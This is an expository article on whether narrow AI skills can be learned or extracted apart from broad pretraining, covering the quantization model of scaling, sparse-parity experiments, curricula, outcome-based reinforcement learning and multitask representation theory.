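# Separating narrow skills from broad pretraining in neural networks

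## What separating a narrow skill from general training would mean

Most of the AI systems that are best at writing software or solving mathematics problems are general systems. Developers trained them on text about almost everything, and skill at code or proofs is one of many results. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) claims, without exceptions, that the most competent system in any domain is now fairly competent in every domain, so the best coding models also know about Roman history and home cooking. To make a model for one domain, developers usually take a general model and train it further.

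"Any domain" is too strong. Michaud and colleagues themselves note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad body of text. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points to AlphaFold, whose large gains in predicting protein shapes came from design and training for that one task. The pattern holds best for work that people do in writing, especially programming. Users do not need a coding assistant to know Roman history, but it is less clear whether the assistant could have become good at code without learning it, or whether anyone could now remove it.

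### How a general model comes about

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given an input $x$, such as a piece of text, the parameters $\theta$ determine the output $f(x;\theta)$. In a language model, the output is a list of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word).

Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the data. For language models the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and certainty costs nothing. The training program works out which way each parameter should move to bring the loss down, shifts them all slightly, and repeats this on more data. What it reduces is the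 average loss over some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, meaning a source of examples $x$ with correct answers $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[L(f(x;\theta),y)]$$

General and narrow training can use the same network and procedure and differ only in the training data $\mathcal{D}$, such as broad web text for general training and Python files for narrow training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and broad pretraining uses data from many domains at once. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained parameters on a smaller, more specific dataset. Training from scratch starts from random parameters instead.

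Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, was built from Kimi K2.5, an open general model, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining to improve coding knowledge, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, between two general models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9. A specialised model can therefore score close to the best general ones, but this one was itself built on a general model. Cursor used the same base and recipe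 for its successor, Composer 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* recounts.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, which Michaud and colleagues cite as an exception to the habit of fine-tuning general models, are a weak exception. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes them as derived from the general Qwen2.5 language models, with continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens. That is far more specialised training than "fine-tuning" suggests, but it is not training from scratch on code. Even the new data was only 70% code, with 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics.

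### Three questions that people run together

A narrow skill, in what follows, is good performance on one limited distribution of inputs, such as Python code or one kind of puzzle. Asking whether such a skill can be separated from general training could mean any of these:

- Can a network learn the skill from narrow data alone?
- Can someone take the skill out of a general model once training is over? The main methods are pruning, which removes components of the trained network, and distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher".
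- Can developers train a general model from the start so that its parts work alone? They might control which parameters each kind of data may change, or build the network out of sub-networks and use only a few at a time.

A skill might require broad data to learn but still fit in a small network once learned. Narrow data might not be enough because the skill depends on simpler skills that such data rarely exercises on their own. Michaud and colleagues constructed an artificial task where this happens.

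Conversely, a network might be able to learn a skill from narrow data even though a general model stores that skill in neurons it also uses for thousands of others. It would then be easy to train a specialist from scratch but hard to cut one out of the general model. Even if cutting fails on an ordinary general model, it may still work on one whose developers planned for it, since ordinary training does nothing to keep skills apart.

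Whether a skill must be learned through broad training is a separate question from whether performing it requires a large model. The success of general models is evidence about how skills are learned, but it does not show that a strong specialist has to be large. A small, capable distilled model does not show that broad training was unnecessary either, because its teacher was trained broadly.

### Why anyone wants a narrow system

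The most obvious motive for separating a narrow skill is to save money. A coding assistant carries a lot of knowledge that programmers will never use, and the model's size makes every query more expensive. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is why we should expect specialised models even when general ones exist. After fine-tuning a model, a company will want to compress it as far as it can while keeping acceptable performance on its task. The post says that how far depends on the task, contrasting translation, which plausibly needs far less computation, with the job of a chief executive, where generality may be worth the cost.

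The safety motives are more speculative, and Michaud and colleagues present them as possibilities. A narrow system may lack dangerous abilities that its job does not require, such as knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers may more easily work out how such a system computes its answers, or verify that it has a desired property. Acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools might leave humans more firmly in control than a few general agents would.

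That last idea owes much to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued for thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than a single mind with its own goals. Each service would perform some task, and some would develop new services. Broad ability would come from coordinating them. He pictured the services as tiles of different sizes covering a space of possible tasks. When a task fell into a gap, a development service would build something to fill it. He saw a safety advantage in this arrangement, because a stable product with a specific purpose can be tested extensively before it is deployed.

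Drexler supported the idea by observing that people learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering separately and in parallel, which works because many blocks of specialised knowledge "have little mutual dependence". If the same holds for neural networks, narrow training should work for many skills. But the human comparison also suggests a limit, because chemists and accountants all learned to read, count and argue before they specialised, which looks much like broad pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

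Drexler's narrow services can still have broad knowledge. His example is machine translation. Turning one string of text into another is a tightly bounded task, but a system does it better the more it knows about sports, chemistry and human motives. Drexler treats limiting a system's knowledge and focusing its training on a task as two possible ways to restrict it. Only limiting its knowledge requires separating a skill from the rest of the model.

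Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that specialists will perform better. They argue that capacity used for one task is unavailable for another, and that training on one task can harm performance on another when the two require conflicting changes to the same parameters, an effect called negative transfer. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm works best on every possible problem. The theorem is weak support because it covers all possible problems, while the tasks people care about are a small, related subset in which one kind of training may well help another. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share structure, so the dispute is about how much structure code shares with, say, legal prose, which the theorem cannot settle.

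### What counts as success

These motives ask for different things, and a method can serve one while failing another. Four measurements keep them apart.

The first criterion is performance on the target distribution, the inputs on which the skill is supposed to work. For a language model, this may be the average loss on held-out text or the share of test problems it solves. The result depends on the choice of target. Predicting the next token in Python files and repairing a fault in a large program are both "coding", but a user will describe the fault in English, so a model that has seen little English may be bad at the repair even if it predicts Python well.

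Size means the number of parameters, which largely determines what a model costs to run. Some networks use only some of their parameters for each token, so describing their size requires both the total and the active number.

Cost covers the data and computation that go into making the narrow model, and it depends heavily on whether the general model that came first is included. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives an invented example in which automating one task from scratch costs \$1 trillion, while a general model costs \$999 billion plus \$1 billion for each task. For a single task the two routes cost the same. For a hundred tasks, training from scratch costs \$100 trillion and the general route about \$1.1 trillion. The post uses the example to argue against a picture in which each service has its own model trained from scratch, though it concedes that Drexler may not have intended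 this picture. A team that can download a general model for free will count only the last \$1 billion, so pruning or distillation will look cheap. Someone asking whether the world could do without general models has to count the full amount. Composer 2 is an intermediate case. If Robinson's quarter is a share of computation, counting the base model adds about a third to what Cursor itself spent on training.

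The remaining measurement is how much ability a model has outside the target skill, since specialised models are often not narrow. Two models can perform almost equally well on the target but very differently elsewhere. Hui and colleagues deliberately kept general and mathematical skills in Qwen2.5-Coder, and they compared training mixes using the 7-billion-parameter version. Trained only on code, the model scored 42.8 on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge; with the 70/20/10 mix it scored 62.9. Its average on a set of common coding tests was 49.8 with only code and 48.3 with the mix. Hui and colleagues write that the mixed recipe outperformed the others, which is true of their overall average, but the all-code version scored slightly higher on coding.

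Whether a narrow model keeps abilities outside its target hardly matters to a company that wants a cheap assistant, since leftover knowledge of recipes does no harm if it costs nothing to store. For anyone who wants a model that cannot help with a pathogen, removing those abilities is almost the whole point. Performance outside the target is also the measurement researchers most easily skip, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it in their image and language models. Even a low score may not be enough, because an ability that returns after a short period of further training was never really gone.

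### Two pictures of a general model

Whether a narrow skill can be separated from general training depends on what a general model is. Michaud and colleagues end with two possibilities. In one, the model's apparent generality comes from a large and diverse set of "crystallized, task-specific circuits", where a circuit is the part of a network's computation that carries out one task. In the other, intelligence comes from a single unified algorithm that the model applies to every task.

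If the collection picture is right, a strong specialist should be possible in principle for any skill, and a developer could make one by finding the relevant circuits and moving them. Suppose a general model contained ten thousand circuits of similar size and Python needed three hundred. A network with about 3% of the capacity should then do as well on Python, though it could be very bad at everything else. Training on narrow data might still fail to produce those circuits if some of them build on others that the data does not exercise. But the missing prerequisites would be a specific set of circuits, which a developer could add without adding unrelated knowledge such as Roman history. Training a model so that its skills can be separated should have few drawbacks, because its computation is already divided into separable parts.

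If a network's skills all depend on a single general algorithm, every approach to separating out a narrow skill would run into trouble. Training on data from one domain might never produce the algorithm, since memorised tricks could lower the loss enough without it. Extracting a skill from a trained network would remove facts about other subjects but little else, because a Python specialist would need the same machinery as a law specialist. Dividing the network during training would either fail or produce several copies of the same algorithm. The safety case for narrow systems would suffer most, because any model strong on its target task would also have general ability that a little more training could redirect to other tasks.

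Goldfeder and colleagues lean towards the collection. They expect a system that both predicts protein folding and folds laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist, unless it divides internally into specialists. They read the use of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, as an admission that such division is needed. Drexler had cited the same kind of model as evidence in 2019, a translation system whose sub-networks came to specialise without anyone assigning them roles, but he described them as specialising in peculiar aspects of syntax and meaning. A network's internal divisions may therefore not match the skills a user would like to buy separately, such as "Python" or "chemistry".

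Some skills may also be easier to separate than others. A network could store facts about Rome apart from the machinery it uses to plan an argument, so that the facts are easy to remove while the planning machinery is shared by everything the network does.

Extraction experiments are only indirect evidence about these pictures. If removing neurons degrades every skill together, that fits a single algorithm, but it fits a collection of circuits equally well if the circuits are nonlocal, meaning that each is spread over many components that also serve other skills. A better test is how the size of the smallest adequate model changes as the target narrows, from all programming to Python to a single Python library. The model should keep shrinking if the collection picture is right and soon stop shrinking if the single-algorithm picture is right, although a poor method of shrinking it would also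 make it stop.

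## Skills that can be learned alone and skills that need others first

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a mathematical version of the idea that a general model is a collection of separate circuits. In this version, broad training is a waste for anyone who wants only one skill. The paper aimed to explain why particular abilities often appear abruptly even though the average loss falls smoothly, along a curve called a power law, as developers add parameters and data.

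### If skills are independent

The model assumes that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some basic skill, and the network has either learned it or not. Some quanta help with prediction far more often than others. Number them from the most used to the least used, and suppose that the share of samples relying on quantum $k$ is

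$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The constant $\alpha>0$ sets how quickly the shares fall, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the number that makes them add up to 1. With $\alpha=1$, the most common skill accounts for about 61% of samples, the next for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%.

Since common skills reduce the loss most, an ideally trained network should learn the quanta in order of frequency. Suppose each sample relies on a single quantum, and that its average loss is $b$ before the network learns that quantum and a lower value $a$ afterwards. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has average loss

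$$L_n=a\sum_{k\le n}p_k+b\sum_{k>n}p_k=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where the last step replaces the sum by an integral. All the loss above the floor $a$ comes from rare skills that the network has not reached yet, and it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. Each new skill is a sudden jump, but the average over thousands of small jumps looks smooth.

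Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a threshold number $\tau$ of relevant samples to learn a quantum. A dataset of $D$ samples contains about $Dp_k$ relevant to quantum $k$, so the network learns that quantum once $D$ reaches $\tau/p_k$.

If a skill appears in one of every 1,000 samples and takes a million relevant samples to learn, a network in broad training must go through a billion samples to learn it. With a dataset of only relevant samples, it needs a million. The other 999 million samples are useful for training a general model, but they don't help the network learn this skill. Broad training also requires more parameters, because a network that learns skills in order of frequency must have room for all the more common ones before it learns a rare one.

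A real target such as Python involves many skills, some of which are also used outside Python. For example, a network could learn English grammar faster from broad data than from the comments in Python files. This is a reason to include some English in the training data, but not to include everything.

Data from real language models are compatible with the theory but test it only weakly. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data, and found that loss fell with size at an exponent of about 0.083. If this is the theory's $\alpha$, halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. They also took 10,000 of the smallest model's confident, correct predictions and grouped those that would push the parameters in similar directions. Many groups looked like a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes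 of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty of this measurement at 0.2 or more.

Two of the model's assumptions look doubtful for language. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, not just one, which suggests that predicting a typical token draws on many quanta, if quanta exist at all. The model also treats skills as independent, so only their frequency determines the order in which a network learns them. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that quanta might form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this kind, in which a network acquires an advanced skill only after learning all its prerequisites one level below. In such a model, removing everything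 except the target skill from the data might make that skill impossible to learn.

### A task made out of smaller tasks

To see whether this happens in actual networks, researchers need a task whose structure they know completely. They often use parity, the task of determining whether a count is even or odd.

In *sparse parity*, the input is a string of $n$ random bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of $k$ positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn from examples which positions matter.

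*Multitask sparse parity* combines many such problems in one dataset. Each task has its own subset of positions, and extra "control bits" at the front show which task applies, with exactly one switched on. Michaud and colleagues designed it to satisfy the assumptions of the quantization model. They gave 500 parity tasks power-law frequencies and trained small networks on the mixture. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, each one suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

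Tasks are no longer independent in *compositional multitask sparse parity*, which Michaud and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on narrow AI. Several control bits can be on at once, and the label is then the parity of the bits at all the corresponding positions. No two tasks share a position. A problem with one control bit on is "atomic", and a problem with several on is "composite".

This made-up example has three control bits and nine task bits. Task A uses positions 1, 4 and 8, task B uses positions 2, 3 and 9, and task C uses positions 5, 6 and 7. The task bits are 101101100 throughout.

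| Control bits | Problem | Bits that count | Number of 1s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | C | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 111 | A, B and C | all nine | 5 | 1 |

A network could get the label in the bottom row directly from all nine bits, or it could work out the labels for A, B and C, which are 0, 1 and 0, and take the parity of those three. The second method gives the same answer and is much easier to learn, provided the network has already learned A, B and C.

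### Twenty-seven networks out of forty, and none out of forty

Michaud and colleagues used 64 task bits and four atomic tasks of 4 bits each in their main experiment. The composite task combined all four, so its label was the parity of 16 bits. They tried two ways of training small networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, using forty random starting points for each way.

In the broad version, every batch contained 2,000 samples of each atomic task and 2,000 of the composite, or 10,000 in all. Of the forty networks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, and most of these needed no more than 200 million.

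In the narrow version, every batch consisted of 2,000 composite samples. None of the forty networks learned the task within 2 billion samples.

The narrow networks failed to learn the composite task despite training on far more examples of it. Composite samples made up only a fifth of each broad batch, so a broad network that succeeded after 200 million samples had trained on about 40 million composite ones, a fiftieth of the number each narrow network received. Memorising couldn't help either group, because 64 bits can form about $1.8\times10^{19}$ different strings. Under the quantization model's assumptions, the narrow networks should have easily outperformed the broad ones.

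Broad training did not guarantee success, since 13 of the broad networks had not learned the composite by the end either. But a gap of 27 to 0 is far too large to be due to chance.

If the networks succeed by the shortcut, extra layers should help, because the first hidden layer can compute the four atomic parities and the second can combine them. Michaud and colleagues also trained networks with only one hidden layer on the same broad data. At the same width, 19 of 40 learned the composite, compared with 27 of 40 deeper networks, a difference that could be chance. The single-layer networks had about 9,000 parameters and the deeper ones 25,600, so the researchers also widened the single layer until the totals matched, and 16 of 40 succeeded. The difference in speed was clearer, with the deeper networks learning much faster even when the parameter counts matched.

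The shallow networks had no second hidden layer in which to combine the atomic results, yet they did better than the networks trained only on composites. Michaud and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of broad data here does not come from building later features on earlier ones, and that tasks can speed each other up without being prerequisites.

### Why a large parity is so hard to find

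In a parity task, a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still predicts the label no better than chance, because the remaining bit flips the answer half the time. The loss therefore stays flat until the network has nearly everything right.

An atomic task has 635,376 possible answers, the number of ways to choose 4 positions out of 64. The composite task requires choosing 16 positions, which gives about $4.9\times10^{14}$ possible answers, roughly 770 million times as many.

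Training follows the gradient, shifting the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, rather than trying the candidates one by one. But the gradient contains almost no information about which candidate is correct. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) gives the basic reason, which is that any two different parities are uncorrelated, meaning they agree on exactly half of all inputs.

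The consequence takes a few lines of algebra. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity of a set $S$ is the product $\chi_S(x)$ of the bits in it, and use squared error as the loss. The gradient for a network $f$ is then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\chi_S-f)^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla f]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\chi_S\,\nabla f]$$

The term $2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla f]$ is the same whichever set is correct, so only the other term depends on the target. That term measures how strongly the network's derivatives correlate with the correct parity. A function cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions, because the squares of its correlations cannot add up to more than a fixed total. If $M$ sets are possible, the informative part of the gradient is therefore typically no more than about $1/\sqrt{M}$ of the derivative's size.

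The signal is about one part in 800 for 4 bits out of 64, and one part in 22 million for 16 bits. A batch of $B$ random samples adds noise of about $1/\sqrt{B}$, so the signal starts to stand out after about $M$ samples, or several hundred thousand for an atomic task and several hundred trillion for the composite. This is a rough estimate for one moment in training, but it agrees with the experiment. Two billion samples are plenty for the atomic tasks but far too few for the composite. But once a network has the four atomic answers, the composite is only a parity of four values.

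Parity itself is an easy problem, so the difficulty comes from the training method. As Kim and Suzuki point out, Gaussian elimination, the textbook way of solving simultaneous equations, can find the hidden positions from a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of bits. It compares samples with one another. Ordinary training runs the network on each sample separately and averages the resulting gradients, which loses the information those comparisons would provide.

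### Showing the steps

Parities also become easy to learn if the training data contains the intermediate results. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved this for a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. The proof arranges the relevant bits in a tree. The network first predicts the parity of each pair of bits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. During training, it receives the correct value at every step.

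For 16 relevant bits, the tree has 15 steps, each combining two earlier values. With 64 input bits, each step involves choosing among at most 3,003 possible pairs, whereas solving the whole problem at once involves choosing among $4.9\times10^{14}$ candidates.

Their general theorem concerns problems of growing size $d$. Some problems exist for which:

- with labels for the intermediate steps, the network reaches any desired error rate $\epsilon$ after a number of updates that grows only as a polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$;
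- without those labels, no learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time does appreciably better than guessing.

The negative half depends on standard but unproved assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. It can only apply to problems harder than parity, because Gaussian elimination solves parity. For parity, Wies and colleagues rely on a separate result about gradient methods. Kim and Suzuki later noted that this result holds only if small errors in the gradient take certain worst-case forms.

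At test time the network builds on its own intermediate answers, so mistakes can accumulate. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, which is manageable if each step is accurate. Kim and Suzuki extended the positive result to a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It could learn any parity in a single update when the correct steps were supplied.

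Something similar happens in ordinary arithmetic. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment on adding 8-digit numbers in which a model trained with the intermediate calculations got over 99% right, while one trained without them got about 35%.

In the theorem, each hard example comes with its own worked steps, whereas the composite samples in the 2025 experiment showed only the final label, and the networks learned the parts from atomic tasks, which were separate, easier problems elsewhere in the data. Broad text contains both kinds of help, since it includes textbooks with worked solutions and simple exercises scattered throughout.

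### When only the final answer earns a reward

Developers now often train models on hard problems by reinforcement learning. They grade only the final answer, not the intermediate steps the model writes out, known as its chain of thought. This makes it easy to train on just the narrow task they care about, so it matters whether a model can learn that task from hard problems alone.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason to doubt it. If a problem takes $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, it solves the whole problem with probability $p^n$. With $p=0.5$ and 16 steps, it succeeds in one attempt out of 65,536 on average, and the failed attempts give it no reward to learn from.

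*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharp result of this kind for a toy problem. The input is a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains, plus a starting point on one of them. The model must name the end of that chain, which it can find by following the links one at a time. Examples are easier when the starting point is closer to the end.

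If a fixed share of the training examples starts within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow links, a method that works from any starting point. The training time grows only as the square of the chain's length. If every example starts far from the end, training achieves almost nothing, even after a time exponential in the length. The reason is similar to the one for parity. On a long route, an untrained model almost certainly jumps somewhere else and is then equally likely to finish on either chain, so whether its first step was correct has almost no effect on the reward.

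The proof covers a single-layer transformer under several simplifying assumptions, but Ran-Milo and colleagues also ran an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained language model. The problems were systems of arithmetic equations, rated by how much reasoning they required. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on an equal mixture of difficulties 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. With a mixture that stopped at difficulty 10, it still solved 91.6% of problems at difficulty 15. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

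The model trained only on hard problems gets half the test problems right, so Ran-Milo and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete failure to generalise. The comparison is still striking, because the better training set contained far fewer problems of the kind on the test, and one version contained none. They also found that variety was not the explanation, since including easy levels still helped substantially when the number of difficulty levels was held fixed.

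*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) offers a way to measure how common such tasks are. For each step, the task-advantage ratio is the probability that the final answer is correct if the model chooses the right operation there, divided by the probability that it is correct if the model does not. In the paper's model of training, the update favours an operation when its ratio is above 1 and suppresses it when the ratio is below 1.

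Parity is hard to learn one bit at a time. Suppose a model goes through $d$ bits and decides at random whether to count each one. Deciding correctly about one bit helps only if the other $d-1$ decisions are also correct. Otherwise, the answer is right half the time. The ratio is therefore $1+1/2^{d-1}$, which for 16 bits exceeds 1 by about 0.00003.

Many problems are easier to learn. If each wrong step halves the chance of a correct answer, the ratio is 2 at every step, however long the problem, and training time grows only as the square of the number of steps. Barzilai and colleagues think that real reasoning problems are usually of this kind, because a partly correct solution tends to improve a language model's chances, and that exponential cases like parity are unlikely in practice. This judgement is plausible, but they report no measurements of the ratio in real models. It is the best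 reason to be cautious about generalizing from parity experiments to real reasoning problems.

In the analysis, success can still depend on earlier training in another way. The analysis assumes that the model already has the component skills and only has to learn when to use each one, but a poor starting point can still prevent it from learning the best answer. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two digits. The answer "1, 1" is always correct, while "2, 2" is correct only if the prompt was 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes 1 at each position. An opening 1 leads to success with probability $p$, and an opening 2 with probability $(1-p)/2$. When $p$ is below one third, opening with 2 succeeds more often, so training moves the model towards "2, 2" and it stays there, correct half the time.

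### Prerequisites are less than breadth

The parity experiment shows that a skill can need prerequisites, which is a weaker claim than saying it needs broad pretraining. The "broad" dataset consisted of one composite task and the four atomic tasks that make it up. Someone who knew those four tasks could have written the same dataset as a short curriculum for one narrow skill.

In the earlier example, a skill accounted for one in 1,000 broad samples and needed a million relevant samples. Suppose this skill now depends on a simpler one that also needs a million. Suppose also that the simpler skill makes up one in 100 samples of the broad data, but occurs on its own in only one in 100,000 samples of the narrow data.

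| Training data | Samples for the simpler skill | Samples for the target skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 million | 1 billion | at most 1.1 billion |
| Narrow | 100 billion | 1 million | about 100 billion |
| Narrow plus a curriculum | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |

Narrow data alone now requires about ninety times more training than broad data, whereas before it required a thousand times less. Adding a million samples of the simpler skill makes narrow data the option that requires the least training again, by a wide margin. Broad data, which doesn't require a list of prerequisites, is the better choice only when nobody knows the prerequisites or has examples of them. That may well be the normal situation for a skill like programming.

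Amani and colleagues tested a curriculum that shows the model most of a correct solution and lets it finish the rest, then hides more of the solution as the model improves. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 1,024 examples of a sequence task built from linked parities. When the model imitated the solutions and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the format of the answer. With the gradually hidden solutions, it learned the task in fewer than 700 iterations. The curriculum added no new problems, so the data stayed as narrow as before, but someone had to supply complete solutions.

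Natural data from a single domain also tends to include easy cases. A collection of Python files contains one-line assignments and trivial loops along with intricate algorithms, so it gives a network something like a mixture of difficulties without data from other domains. The composite-only parity dataset has no easy cases. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects of similar strength. The closest real equivalent might be a set of competition mathematics problems with only the final answers.

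*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used a set of simple tests to track ordinary language models through pretraining. Skills appeared in a similar order across different models, and composite skills appeared after the elementary ones they combine. This order is consistent with the elementary skills being prerequisites, but it does not show that they were necessary. A test that requires two abilities is usually harder to pass than a test of either one, even if the network learned the two independently. Elementary skills may also be more common in the data. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing the elementary examples from the training data and checking whether the composite skills still appeared at the same point in training.

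The speed of learning gives less direct evidence that some skills depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another and the number learned grows in proportion to the steps, though it does not claim that this fully describes scaling. In this model, rare skills are learned sooner than their frequency alone would suggest. A chain of prerequisites could produce that pattern, and Michaud and colleagues note that hierarchical tasks do produce it in a toy setting. Other kinds of interaction between skills could also produce it.

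The equation-solving experiment on Qwen is stronger evidence in one respect, because Ran-Milo and colleagues removed the easy examples and performance dropped. But those examples were simpler versions of the same task, and the model had already been broadly pretrained, so the result cannot show what it would have lacked without that pretraining. Amani and colleagues found that their curriculum did not benefit models whose pretraining had already covered most of the problem types. Broad pretraining may have supplied the easier steps, or the models may have had little left to learn.

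## How training on many tasks speeds up learning of each

Training on one task can help a network learn another even when neither is part of the other. Finding fractures and finding pneumonia in X-rays are separate tasks, but both require identifying edges, bones and soft tissue from raw pixels. An intermediate description of the input in terms of such features is called a representation. If two tasks need the same representation, examples of either can help a network learn it. Broad data might therefore be useful even to someone who already has examples of every prerequisite for their task.

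There are two accounts of how training on many tasks speeds up learning of each. The statistical account concerns how many examples are needed to determine the right representation, assuming that training always finds the best fit to the data. The optimisation account concerns how quickly training learns that representation, even when examples are unlimited.

### Dividing the cost of a representation

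Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out a simple case. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, but the answers depend on only $k$ combinations of them, called features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. A matrix $B$ turns the input into features, and task $t$ gives those features its own weights $w_t$:

$$y=w_t^\top B^\top x+\text{noise}$$

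All the tasks share $B$. The learner gets $n_1$ examples of each of $T$ source tasks and fits $B$ and the source weights together. It then keeps $B$ fixed and uses $n_2$ examples of a new target task to fit only that task's $k$ weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error on the target exceeds the best possible error by about

$$\frac{dk}{n_1T}+\frac{k}{n_2}\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\frac{d}{n_2}\ \text{for the target alone}$$

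The matrix $B$ has $dk$ entries, and every source example helps to determine them. The target's own examples only have to determine $k$ weights.

Suppose that $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and the acceptable excess error is 0.1. Learning the target task alone takes about 10,000 examples. With a shared representation, 200 target examples are enough if the source tasks supply 200,000 examples in total, for instance 2,000 from each of 100 tasks.

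Sharing therefore cuts the number of target examples by a factor of 50 but multiplies the total by 20. Someone who wants only the target skill and can collect 10,000 examples of it has no reason to train on the other tasks. Sharing reduces the total only for someone who wants many of the tasks, since training a hundred separate specialists would take about a million examples. On this account, broad data substitutes for target data that is hard to get.

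Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved a more general bound that also covers neural networks. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of possible representations and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of possible task-specific functions on top of them. Let $C$ measure the complexity of a set, which is roughly its number of adjustable parameters. With $n$ examples of each of $t$ training tasks and $m$ examples of the new one, the excess error is at most on the order of

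$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

The fraction under the first root equals $C(\mathcal{H})/(nt)+C(\mathcal{F})/n$. The first term, for the shared representation, shrinks with the total number of examples, $nt$, while the second, for the part specific to each task, shrinks only with the $n$ examples per task. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (Bairaktari, Blanc and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar bound, in which each task needs enough examples to be learned if the representation were already known, and the tasks together need enough to identify the representation.

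Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same input distribution, while Du and colleagues require only that the source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. Web text and Python files have very different distributions, so neither result gives a number for a language model.

### When more tasks add nothing

The symbol $\nu$ stands for task diversity, the extent to which the training tasks cover the space of features. Du and colleagues define diversity exactly for the linear case. They put the weights $w_1,\dots,w_T$, each of length about 1, side by side in a matrix $W$. Its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_k$ measure how heavily the tasks use each of $k$ independent directions in feature space, and their squares add up to about $T$. The tasks are diverse if

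$$\sigma_k^2\ \ge\ c\,\frac{T}{k}$$

for some constant $c>0$. In other words, even the least-used direction gets at least a fixed fraction of an equal share.

The bound fails without this condition. Suppose there are two features and 100 source tasks, all with weights $(1,0)$. These tasks are equivalent to one task with 100 times the data. No label depends on the second feature, so the data contain no information about how to compute it. If the target task uses that feature, the learned representation may omit it, and more data from the source tasks won't recover it. As $\nu$ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

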